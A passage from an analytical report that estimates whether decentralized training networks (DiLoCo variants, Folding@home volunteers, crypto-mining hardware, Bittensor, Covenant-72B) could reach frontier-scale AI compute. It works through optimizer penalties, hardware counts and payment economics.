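Most of the progress since 2025 has come from changing how replicas turn gradients into updates. MuLoCo (Thérien, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaced AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across directions, which leaves the replicas' updates better aligned. In tests with up to 16 replicas, the penalty shrank as models grew. At 15 billion parameters, 16 replicas nearly matched a single one, and the model did as well on benchmarks as one trained ordinarily with AdamW. This is good evidence that using a moderate number of replicas does little harm in a larger model, although a centralized developer could also switch to Muon.

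Horoi and colleagues instead evened out the strength of the averaged update across its directions, a method they call IsoLoCo. With 128 replicas, it reduced the penalty from 16.5 to 9.7 percent. In a test with 8 replicas, weakening only the strongest directions gave nearly the full benefit, so a few dominant directions seem to cause much of the penalty.

Belilovsky and colleagues compared several optimizers on up to 96 replicas. They also lengthened the period over which AdamW and similar optimizers average past gradients, to compensate for the smaller batch on each replica. These are their losses at 512 million parameters with an exchange every 30 steps:

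| Optimizer | Ordinary training | 8 replicas | 32 replicas | 96 replicas | Increase at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.785 | 2.958 | 12% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.677 | 2.787 | 8% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.618 | 2.676 | 4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.625 | 2.663 | 2% |

SOAP and SPlus estimate which directions in the gradients vary together and rescale along those directions instead of parameter by parameter. This makes the noise in the updates more even, so it does less harm when the network averages them.

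The 2 percent figure for SPlus somewhat understates the penalty for decentralizing, because SPlus is not the best optimizer for ordinary training. A centralized developer would pick SOAP, and SPlus on 96 replicas is 3.9 percent worse than centralized SOAP. By the same rough conversion, that difference is equivalent to a factor of 2.2 in compute. Epoch AI's extrapolation gives 2.4 for 96 replicas, so the best optimizer in the study brings the compute penalty back to about what the extrapolation predicts. Nobody has tested whether this would hold at thousands of replicas.

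These gains are harder to keep with the compression that slow links require. SparseLoCo, the optimizer behind Covenant-72B, can send less data than DiLoCo and still reach a lower loss. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, a model with 512 million parameters, 32 replicas and an interval of 50 reached a loss of 2.88 when each replica sent one value in 16, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo, which sent every value, and 2.69 for ordinary training. But when each replica sent only one value in 64, as in Covenant-72B, the loss was 3.00, worse than DiLoCo's. Covenant-72B had fewer replicas, a shorter interval and a far larger model, all of which should help. How much learning efficiency it lost is unknown, because its developers considered an identical centralized run too expensive and complicated.

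Overlapping communication with computing can also make learning less efficient, because replicas continue from parameters that don't yet include the others' latest work. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of doing this with 134 million parameters and 16 replicas. DiLoCo without overlap had a loss of 3.143, compared with 3.154 for the paper's new method and 3.445 for Eager DiLoCo, an earlier method with overlap. Overlap can therefore add very little loss, depending on the method, but all of them did worse with 16 replicas than with 2.

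### Replicas are not machines

In the experiments, the learning penalty depends on the number of replicas, and each replica can consist of many machines. If 10,000 home computers were grouped into pipelines of 80, they would form only 125 replicas, and the extrapolated penalty would fall from a factor of 6 to about 2.6, not counting losses from the pipelines themselves. A server with eight data-center chips can hold a larger share of a model than a home computer can, so it needs fewer partners to form a replica. In single-owner designs such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a replica can be a large group of chips, so a handful of replicas may be enough. The penalty therefore most affects networks of small machines, which need either many replicas or long pipelines.

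*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) estimates that distributing a run over ordinary internet links roughly triples its hardware cost at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the cost rises more steeply beyond that.

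## Folding@home: how much computing volunteers have supplied

A network can make up for lost learning efficiency with more hardware if someone supplies it. The largest donation of computing so far went to Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. In April 2020 it reported a speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network this fast could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. But Folding@home did not intend its figure to measure how fast its machines could train a language model, and a more careful conversion gives roughly a tenth of the reported speed or less.

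### The spring of 2020

Folding@home had been running for almost twenty years when the pandemic began. At the start of March 2020 its speed was about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push*. Then the project turned to the new coronavirus. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. They think many people joined because they felt helpless and wanted something to do. The lockdowns also freed up hardware. One contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's user forum, joined in mid-March with a workstation that sat unused while its owner worked from home on a laptop.

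The peak was brief. The figure usually cited for it is 2.43 × 10¹⁸, but users in the same thread saw the total reach 2.6 × 10¹⁸ before it fell to 2.19 × 10¹⁸, a drop that one of them blamed on the heat. Later that year the total stood at 2.11 × 10¹⁸, but only after the number of Nvidia graphics cards had jumped from 220,000 to 423,000 within two weeks. According to *Over 2 exaflops!*, all the new cards were in Linux machines, while every other category shrank. Users suspected a company's test farm. Nobody could confirm this, but some of the “volunteers” may have been firms with spare hardware. In a later thread, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, users looked back on a downturn at the end of the COVID period.

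Other projects have attracted many people but much less computing. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life from 1999 until March 2020, had over 5 million participants, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*. The company builds infrastructure for decentralized AI, so it has an interest in the subject. Participant totals like this can include everyone who ever signed up. World Community Grid, another volunteer project, has registered 5.5 million computers, of which about 58,000 are active.

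BOINC, the software platform behind many such projects, gives a better idea of how many computers take part at once. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) cites 790,000 active computers with a combined 4.15 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second on 17 March 2020. Folding@home's reported peak was more than fifty times as high, from a similar number of machines. Graphics cards probably account for most of the difference. At the speeds Zimmerman and colleagues assume, 280,000 graphics cards supplied almost 90 percent of Folding@home's arithmetic, and 4.8 million processor cores supplied the rest.

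### Why proteins are easier than language models

Simulating even a small protein as it folds could once have taken a single computer thousands of years. Folding@home's founders worked out how to replace one long simulation with many short, independent ones. A volunteer's computer downloads one of these work units, runs it for tens of minutes to a few days, and sends back the result, contacting the project's servers only at the beginning and the end. Statistical methods then combine the short simulations into a picture of slow movements that none of them captured in full. The project's own review, *Folding@home* (2023), lists the development of these methods among the project's early achievements.

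Some of the coronavirus work had to be done in sequence. To find out how the virus's spike protein opens, Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 short simulations on Microsoft's cloud, ranked the resulting shapes by how promising they looked, and started the next 22 from the best ones, repeating this for up to 22 rounds. This produced a varied set of starting shapes, from which volunteers' computers could then run the remaining simulations in parallel.

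Training a language model resembles the part that ran in the cloud, except that it has hundreds of thousands of rounds and every machine needs the latest parameters. It also moves far more data per device than Folding@home did. In mid-April 2020, Folding@home's servers received about 6 terabytes of results per hour, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*, which is 6 megabytes per device when spread over a million devices. When Diskin and colleagues trained a language model with volunteers in 2021, the average device used 6.95 gigabytes per hour, more than a thousand times as much, for a model with only 17 million parameters.

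Even with such light traffic, Folding@home struggled to keep its volunteers' machines supplied with work. Its director said that staff had to spend some of their time clearing server space instead of setting up projects. A user in *Over 2 exaflops!* observed that the servers handed out no more than 130,000 work units an hour and guessed that the machines already connected needed over 400,000. If that guess is roughly right, many of the machines in the headline figure were waiting for work.

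### What the peak was worth

Epoch AI's conversion multiplies 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by the number of seconds in 100 days, as if that figure were a speed measured on the kind of arithmetic that training uses. The figure is not a measurement, and it is for a different kind of arithmetic.

The first problem is what counts as an operation. Graphics cards can calculate functions such as exponentials and square roots very quickly, while an ordinary PC processor (the x86 type) needs many steps. Folding@home's *FLOPS*, which explains the project's method, counts an exponential as one “native” FLOP but 20 “x86” FLOP, roughly the number a PC processor would need. The x86 count is sensible for comparing protein simulations across different machines, but training consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which count as one operation either way, so the native figure is the relevant one.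 On 25 March 2020 the project's table, reproduced in AnandTech's *Folding at home reaches exascale*, listed 1.55 × 10¹⁸ x86 FLOP per second and 0.77 × 10¹⁸ native. The famous 2.43 × 10¹⁸ is an x86 figure, and at the same ratio its native equivalent is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸.

Folding@home also counted every device that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days, including those that had since left. Restarting the software could create a duplicate, and one user with a single PC appeared as 13 active clients. In their paper, Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window, and reported a peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ x86 FLOP per second, less than half the website's figure. Their device counts and assumed speeds imply a native peak of 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

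The estimate needs two more deductions. The first is for utilization, and the 40 percent that Meta's Llama run achieved would be excellent for home computers. The second is for falling participation, because a 100-day run would outlast the peak. The number of Nvidia cards was 356,000 in late March, which was below the April peak, and it had dropped to 220,000 before the unexplained jump, so half the peak speed seems a fair average.

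| Correction | FLOP per second | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Native instead of x86 operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Devices active within 3 days instead of 50 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 40 percent utilization | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Half the peak, for the decline | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate in the last row may be too low. Both the website and the paper use a fixed speed for every graphics card, 1.67 × 10¹² native FLOP per second, which Zimmerman and colleagues chose to be conservative. A GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014, can run three times as fast. If the typical card was as fast as that one, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So the volunteers of 2020 could have supplied between 1 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, if the network could keep them all busy and before any deduction for learning efficiency. That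 is 15 to 40 times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but at most an eighth of GPT-4's.

Gensyn finds that the cluster that trained GPT-4 was about three times as fast as Folding@home at its reported peak. Based on native operations and the three-day count, the cluster was four to twelve times as fast, depending on which card speed is correct.

Volunteers supplied this computing during a pandemic, when the cause was very popular, so the level of early March 2020, about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, is a better guide to ordinary times. That is probably an x86 figure too, since 30,000 graphics cards at the project's x86 rate would give almost exactly that number. With the same corrections for native operations and utilization, it would yield about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days.

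### Volunteers who trained neural networks

Volunteers have also helped to train neural networks, mostly by doing the parts that need little communication. Between 2017 and 2021, the Go program Leela Zero learned from over ten million games it played against itself on volunteers' computers. Leela Chess Zero applies the same idea to chess. A game makes a good work unit because it needs only a copy of the current network and produces a short record of moves. The organizers then train the network centrally on the collected games. This is nearly the same division of labor as in INTELLECT-2, where most machines only wrote attempts. MLC@Home, a BOINC project, avoided the communication problem instead by having volunteers train many small, independent models.

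Diskin and colleagues attempted the harder task of having all the volunteers train a single model together. Their system, DeDLOC, uses ordinary data parallelism with very large batches. Each device processes text at its own pace, and the devices average their gradients once the group has processed enough for one batch. A slow laptop contributes fewer examples, and if somebody leaves, the others make up the rest of the batch. Because the batch size stays the same whoever takes part, the training is mathematically the same as large-batch training in a data center and avoids the replica drift that occurs in DiLoCo.

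About twice a minute, DeDLOC recalculates which device should do what, based on each one's computing speed and bandwidth. A machine with a fast connection but no graphics card may only average other people's gradients. In most steps of earlier tests with several hundred volunteers, at least one participant had network trouble, which would have ruined an average over the whole group. DeDLOC can therefore average within small groups and reshuffle them, so that a failure affects only one group at a time.

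In a test on 16 identical cloud machines, slowing the connections to between 50 and 200 Mbps made training about 2.5 times slower. Reassigning the work in this way, with four extra machines for averaging and eight part-time ones, brought training back to 74 percent of its original speed.

The real run produced sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other volunteers contributed 91 devices, some of them free cloud accounts rather than home computers. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once. The organizers added 16 rented graphics cards. Training took 8 days and ran 1.8 times as fast as on a server with eight Nvidia V100 chips. SahajBERT classified Bengali news articles correctly 92.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for XLM-R, a model with 560 million parameters that covers 100 languages and was trained on 500 data-center chips. It scored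 slightly lower than XLM-R at recognizing names, 95.5 against 96.5.

This is a good result for a language with few models of its own, and it shows that people will donate hardware for a model they want. But it is very modest evidence about scale, because the whole collaboration was about as fast as 14 V100s, or roughly two H100s. sahajBERT was also unusually well suited to this kind of training. It reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each number it has to send and fits on almost any GPU. A model with tens of billions of parameters has neither advantage. Diskin and colleagues call the best way to recruit volunteers an open question.

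### How much hardware is in people's homes

In principle, far more hardware is available than Folding@home ever attracted. If 200 million gaming graphics cards are in use worldwide, and a typical one does 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training (a fortieth of an H100's speed), together they equal 5 million H100s. That is about a third of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted among the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The number of cards and their typical speed are both round assumptions, and either could be off by a factor of two. Computers without a graphics card would add little.

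The 280,000 cards active at Folding@home's peak would be 0.14 percent of this stock. If the same number of people each contributed today's typical card, the network would have 7,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. So Epoch AI's figure, although too high for the machines of 2020, is about right for the same number of volunteers today. The gain comes mainly from newer cards, which have special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic that many older cards lack. Diskin and colleagues, for example, had to run the GTX 1080 Ti at full 32-bit precision.

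Volunteers would still leave over time, and the replicas would still learn less efficiently. If average participation is again half the peak, the network would have 140,000 cards. In pipelines of 80, these would form 1,750 replicas, and Epoch AI's extrapolation from the DiLoCo experiments implies a fourfold loss of efficiency at that number. That would leave about 3 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP, less than 1/300 of even the lower estimate for the frontier in late 2026. This assumes 40 percent utilization, which is generous for pipelines that run over home connections.

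A much bolder claim, that a quarter of US home computers would out-compute Anthropic, circulated in June 2026 but is probably wrong, because most home computers have no gaming card. If a fifth of the world's gaming cards are in the United States, a quarter of those would be 10 million cards, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of the 820,000 at New Carlisle, Amazon's data center for Anthropic, as of November 2026, and Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. A quarter of home computers would almost match New Carlisle if each of the roughly 130 million US households had one computer with a typical gaming card. That would be some 33 million machines, or about 810,000 H100-equivalents.

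At the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated New Carlisle's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, the claim would have been nearly true, but only of peak speed and only for that site. Turnout is the larger problem, because a quarter of all owners is almost 180 times the share that Folding@home reached at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. Bitcoin mining suggests that payment can attract far more hardware than goodwill can.

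## Bitcoin and Ethereum mining: how much hardware payment has attracted

Bitcoin pays its miners about $10 billion a year, and their machines draw more than 20 gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that a decentralized network could in principle gather frontier-scale hardware. Bitcoin is good evidence that strangers will invest tens of billions of dollars in hardware if a network pays them. But its machines can't train a model, and AI chips are far more expensive to attract and keep.

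### How a mining network pays strangers

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central operator. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each miner runs the block through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number, and keeps changing a small part of the block until the result falls below a threshold. Guessing is the only known way to do this. The first miner to succeed receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus the users' transaction fees. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses.

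About every two weeks, the software adjusts the threshold so that a new block still appears roughly every ten minutes. The network therefore creates about 450 bitcoins a day no matter how many machines take part, and each miner can expect a share in proportion to its hash rate. When the price of bitcoin rises, miners switch on older machines and buy new ones until the added competition has used up the extra profit. Bitcoin's hash rate grew about tenfold between 2020 and the end of 2025, according to VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025).

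Falling prices have the opposite effect, but a weaker one. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report, describes a drop from about $78,000 to $58,100 per coin between 2 and 25 November 2026. Around 100 EH/s went offline in the first half of the month, but on 21 November the hash rate was about 1,035 EH/s, only 3 percent lower than on 2 November. A miner who has already paid for a machine keeps it running as long as the revenue covers the electricity.

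Miners' income follows the price much more closely. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) gives daily revenue per EH/s for the week to 2 November, which comes to $12.9 billion a year across the whole network. At the 25 November price, the annual figure was $9.6 billion.

Bitcoin's electricity use has to be estimated because nobody can meter it directly. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, or an average of 21.7 gigawatts. The estimate is based largely on a survey of companies with a little over half of the hash rate.

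### What the Bitcoin machines are worth

Epoch AI values Bitcoin's infrastructure by multiplying the hash rate by the cost of building new capacity:

943 EH/s × $30 million per EH/s ≈ $28 billion

The $30 million per EH/s comes from the mining company IREN's *November 2024 Monthly Investor Update* (2024). IREN assumed $18.9 million for the machines and $750,000 per megawatt for buildings and power supply, which adds $11.3 million at 15 megawatts per EH/s. At the November 2026 hash rate, the total would be $31 billion.

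This is the cost of replacing the whole network with efficient new machines, not what miners have spent or could get by selling. At IREN's efficiency, the network would need only 14 gigawatts for 943 EH/s. It actually uses more electricity, so many of its machines must be older and worth less, although they also need more buildings and power connections.

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion (Comben 2026, *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*), so $28 billion would pay for three-quarters of one. A megawatt of AI capacity costs about 19 times as much as a megawatt of mining capacity, so Bitcoin's power consumption is a poor guide to how much AI hardware the same money could buy. With as many chips per megawatt as Colossus 2, a 0.75-gigawatt data center would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they could perform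 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Bitcoin-sized investment. That would be a frontier training run in late 2026, before any deduction for learning efficiency.

Frontier companies invest such sums much faster. New Carlisle, a single site serving one customer, added about 520,000 H100-equivalents between the end of 2025 and November 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt and with as many H100-equivalents per gigawatt as Colossus 2, that capacity would have cost about $17 billion, though the actual figure depends on what Amazon paid for its chips. Bitcoin's miners took well over a decade to build a network worth less than twice that estimate.

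### Ethereum's graphics cards

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is a closer precedent because its miners mostly used graphics cards. Its hash function depended on fast memory, which limited the advantage of specialized chips. On 15 September 2022, in a change called the Merge, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which owners put up their coins as security and take turns adding blocks.

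Until then, Ethereum mining paid about as much as Bitcoin mining does now. The Block's *Ethereum mining, staking revenues down more than 50% in September* (2022) reports revenue of $406.86 million for September, 51.7 percent less than in August. August's revenue was therefore about $840 million, or $10.1 billion a year at that rate.

A blog post, *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (Gregable, 2022), estimates that roughly 20 million graphics cards were mining Ethereum. This is plausible given the network's hash rate, which *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik et al., 2023) puts at 874 terahashes (trillion guesses) per second a week before the Merge. Divided among 20 million cards, that is 44 million guesses per second each, and benchmarks collected in *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) suggest 37 to 52 million for a typical card. But some large rigs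 seem to have used cards about twice as fast, and if those were typical, there may have been only 10 million cards.

If each card had a fortieth of the speed of an H100, as assumed above for today's gaming cards, 20 million cards would equal 500,000 H100s. The average mining card was probably slower. In a sample from November 2021, 45 percent of the cards were made by AMD, and a third of those were RX 580s, a 2017 model with about a quarter of the assumed speed. Halving the average speed gives 250,000 H100-equivalents. If there were only 10 million cards, they would have had to be faster to do the same amount of mining, and at a fortieth of an H100 each they would also equal 250,000 H100s. The estimate could still be off by a factor of two.

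| | Bitcoin | Ethereum before the Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips that can only mine | Mostly graphics cards |
| Hash rate | 1,035 EH/s (21 November 2026) | 874 TH/s (7 September 2022) |
| Power | 21.7 GW (December 2025) | 3.3 GW (peak, 13 May 2022) |
| Payment to miners, per year | $9.6 billion (25 November 2026) | $10.1 billion (August 2022) |
| AI hardware it amounts to | None | About 250,000 H100-equivalents |

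Two years later, the largest AI data center had only 80,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, Ethereum's cards could have performed almost 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4, but they could not have trained one model together. If 20 million cards were grouped into pipelines of 80, they would form 250,000 replicas of the model, and each replica would process only about 250 tokens of a batch the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

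Most of this hardware was not idle gaming equipment either. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* describes the network as mostly small-scale and individual miners, but even small miners often built machines for mining. In McDonald's data from the mining pool Nanopool, computers that probably had a single card made up 31 percent of the machines but supplied only 3 percent of the hash rate. Nearly three-quarters of the hash rate came from larger rigs, typically with about six cards. Kiffer and colleagues cite estimates that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards during the boom and bought at least a tenth of those produced between October 2020 and March 2022.

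When the payments stopped, most of the hardware left. At least 41 percent of the hash rate moved to other coins at first, according to Kiffer and colleagues. But those coins paid too little to support so many miners, and mining soon earned about an eighth of what it had on Ethereum. Five months later, 12 percent of the hash rate was still on them. Some owners kept mining because they expected prices to recover, and at least one used his machines to heat his workshop. Many others sold their cards. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that many models had already halved in price that year. The mining companies Hut 8 and HIVE switched theirs to AI and other computing, though both reported large losses.

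### Where the analogy fails

Anyone can verify a winning guess in mining by running the hash function once, so the network can pay strangers without trusting them. Checking an update to a language model is harder, because it requires repeating some of the work or testing whether the update improves the model.

Mining also needs hardly any communication. In Teraz.sk's *Bitcoin od začiatku októbra stratil takmer štvrtinu hodnoty* (2026), the head of a company that operates mining machines says satellite internet is sometimes enough. Miners can therefore set up in remote places with cheap power and shut down when electricity gets expensive. A training network would have to compete for sites with good connections and reliable power.

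Another difference is that miners don't need to find customers for their calculations, because Bitcoin's software issues new coins for every block. Users' fees added only 0.61 percent to the value of the new coins in the period covered by BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Almost all of the miners' income therefore comes from people who buy and hold bitcoin. A training network can also issue its own coins, but they have value only if people want them.

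A training network's biggest problem is that AI chips have other uses. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so its owner tends to keep mining through a slump, as most did in November 2026, but the owner of an H100 can rent it to someone else as soon as the network pays less than the market rate. Ethereum's graphics cards had other uses too, but none that could have absorbed millions of them at once.

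Some mining companies are moving toward AI. IREN's *October 2024 Monthly Investor Update* (2024) estimates that the company's 1,896 AI chips, which took up less than 0.5 percent of its data-center capacity, could earn $32 million a year after electricity if customers rented all of them, or about 14 percent of what its entire mining business was earning. The chips cost much more to buy, however, and in the Cambridge survey only about 10 percent of miners had allocated any power to AI. Core Scientific, another mining company, plans to stop mining entirely by the end of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* (2026).

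### What token networks pay today

Several networks already try to pay for AI computing with new coins. The best-known is Bittensor, which distributes new coins, called TAO, among more than a hundred subnets, each with its own task. It halved its issuance in December 2025, from 7,200 TAO a day to 3,600, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (Bevah, 2026) gives a price of $264.83 for 7 September. At that price, the issuance is worth about $350 million a year across all subnets, less than 4 percent of what Bitcoin pays.

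Only part of that goes to training. BTC-ECHO lists Templar, the subnet on which Covenant-72B was trained, among the main recipients but gives no share. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* puts the share of Chutes, a subnet that runs finished models for users, at 9.3 percent. If Templar received as much, it would have about $32 million a year, enough to rent roughly 1,850 H100s at $2.00 an hour, the rate IREN assumed in 2024. Epoch AI observed a similar scale in December 2025, when Templar's throughput was 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 2,250 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Some of the money also has to pay the validators, who check the participants' work.

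The income is unreliable. A subnet receives new TAO only if investors put more money into it than they take out, so its budget depends on investors' expectations as well as its work. TAO's price also swings widely. It fell 10.9 percent in one day in November 2026 (Brooks, 2026, *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*), while participants' rent and electricity bills stayed the same. Each subnet is also limited to 192 miners (Bittensor's term for the participants who do the computing), which favors people with whole servers over people with one graphics card.

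Networks that accept small devices can report much higher device counts, but most of those devices may be inactive. Comben reports that Acurast, which pays people for the use of their smartphones, has registered more than 335,000 phones, of which about 40,000, or 12 percent, are fully active on an average day. McDonald found that about 69,000 of the 200,000 computers registered at Nanopool, or 34 percent, were active each day. Part of that gap arose because retired machines stayed on the list.

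Acurast's co-founder claims that the active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers. That may be true for the tasks they do, such as collecting data from websites and running small models, but they aren't suitable for training large models because they have little memory and often disconnect. Like Bittensor, Acurast funds its rewards by creating new coins. Customers don't pay the phone owners directly.

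### The yearly cost of frontier hardware

A network at the frontier in late 2026 would need enough hardware for a run of 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For the lower figure, in 100 days and at 40 percent utilization:

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 290,000 H100-equivalents

290,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.00 ≈ $5.1 billion a year

The upper figure requires five times as much of everything.

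| | Per year | H100-equivalents at $2.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor, all subnets (September 2026) | $0.35 billion | 20,000 |
| Bitcoin (25 November 2026) | $9.6 billion | 550,000 |
| Ethereum (August 2022) | $10.1 billion | 580,000 |
| Needed for 10²⁷ FLOP | $5.1 billion | 290,000 |
| Needed for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $25 billion | 1.45 million |

These figures assume no loss of learning efficiency. At half the efficiency, the cost would double to between $10 and $51 billion a year. Payments on Bitcoin's scale would then barely reach the bottom of the frontier range. The cost would also keep rising, because frontier runs grow much faster than chips get cheaper.

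A network could pay less if participants accepted less than the market rate. A $38 billion site implies a price of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. An owner who wrote off the hardware over five years would need about $6,800 a year to cover hardware and electricity, compared with $17,500 from renting it out. Paying only that much would reduce the network's bill to between $2 billion and $10 billion before learning losses, but it would leave owners no profit. Owners of idle chips might accept even less, perhaps only the cost of electricity, but they would withdraw them whenever a better-paying customer appeared. Some participants could also stay for a while in the hope that the coin's price would rise, as some Ethereum miners did after the Merge.

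The network would also need a source of money. Bitcoin can pay $9.6 billion a year because its roughly 20 million existing coins are worth over a trillion dollars, so new coins dilute existing holdings by less than 1 percent a year. All TAO was worth about $3 billion in March 2026, according to CVJ.CH, which is less than one year's payments for the smaller of the two frontier networks. Revenue from customers could replace new coins, but it would be hard to charge much for a model with open weights because anyone could download it and run it elsewhere.

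## Covenant-72B: a large run on pooled data-center servers

Bittensor's payments have already funded one large training run, Covenant-72B. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4. Anyone could join without permission, but in practice they needed a server that costs as much as a house. The run is good evidence that a small group of strangers can train a decent model together, but much weaker evidence that the group could grow large enough to train at frontier scale.

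### How the run worked

Covenant AI, the team behind the Templar subnet, started the run on 12 September 2025. Each participant trained a full copy of the model on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, participants trained for 30 steps in a fixed 20-minute window, then exchanged compressed updates.

Participants exchanged updates through online storage folders rather than connecting to one another directly. Each participant set up a folder, uploaded its updates there, and posted the folder's location and a read-only key on Bittensor's blockchain, according to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run. The other participants then downloaded the updates from that folder. The blockchain keeps a time-stamped record of who contributed, which is needed to determine who gets paid.

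Validators use a method called Gauntlet to decide which updates to use. They test how much each update lowers the model's loss, rank the participants, and screen out suspected copies of other people's work. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round. The network accepted at most 20 per round, and 16.9 on average. Almost a third of the submitted updates therefore had no effect on the model, although some of those may have been copies that took little computation to make.

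Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. They counted registrations on the blockchain, and 70 is a minimum because a registration can change hands. But one person can hold several registrations, so the number of independent people could be lower.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
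| Nodes per exchange | Up to 14 | Up to 20 |
| Chips in those nodes | Up to 112 H100s | Up to 160 B200s |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reported time per exchange | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone |

The other large run of this kind trained Consilience 40B, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research. Epoch AI puts its training compute at no more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it may have used as much compute as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B differed mainly in letting participants join without approval, which Consilience required.

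### Who could actually join

The hardware requirement follows from the model's size. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1.2 terabytes for 72 billion parameters. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes in total, while eight H100s, the standard node in INTELLECT-1, have 0.64. A participant could link several older servers instead, but Covenant AI advised that anyone with fewer than eight B200s or the equivalent would not be competitive.

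A B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so such a server counts as 18 H100-equivalents. It costs about $580,000, including its share of the building and power supply, at the $32,000 per H100-equivalent implied by the price of a $38 billion data center. If it needs as much electricity per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, it draws about 15 kilowatts, as much as ten electric space heaters. A few enthusiasts may have such a server at home, but nearly all of these servers must have been in data centers. This makes it hard to believe the claim in *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) that the participants used home internet connections. The article was published by BlockEden.xyz, which sells infrastructure for blockchain applications.

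It is unclear whether the participants owned or rented their servers, but renting seems more likely for most. The run lasted only a few months, the reward was a coin with a volatile price, and at least 70 registrations passed through some 24 places, so the typical participant did not stay to the end. Covenant AI was also developing Basilica, a platform for renting computing power, with its own training runs in mind. If most of the servers were rented, the network was competing with cloud companies' other customers for chips, at the expense of TAO holders, rather than bringing idle hardware into use.

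Participation was open, but Covenant AI made the decisions about the run. It chose the model, the training text and the rules for rewards, and it shortened each round when it noticed that participants had found ways to work faster. One validator, normally the one with the most coins staked, kept the official copy of the model for participants who joined late or lost synchronization. This validator was a weak point because it sometimes ran out of memory, which caused participants to lose synchronization.

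### How fast the network was

The developers' figures imply that the network processed roughly 141,000 tokens per second. The model had processed about 1.09 trillion tokens after 6,100 rounds, or 179 million tokens per round, and a round took 1,270 seconds, including the exchange.
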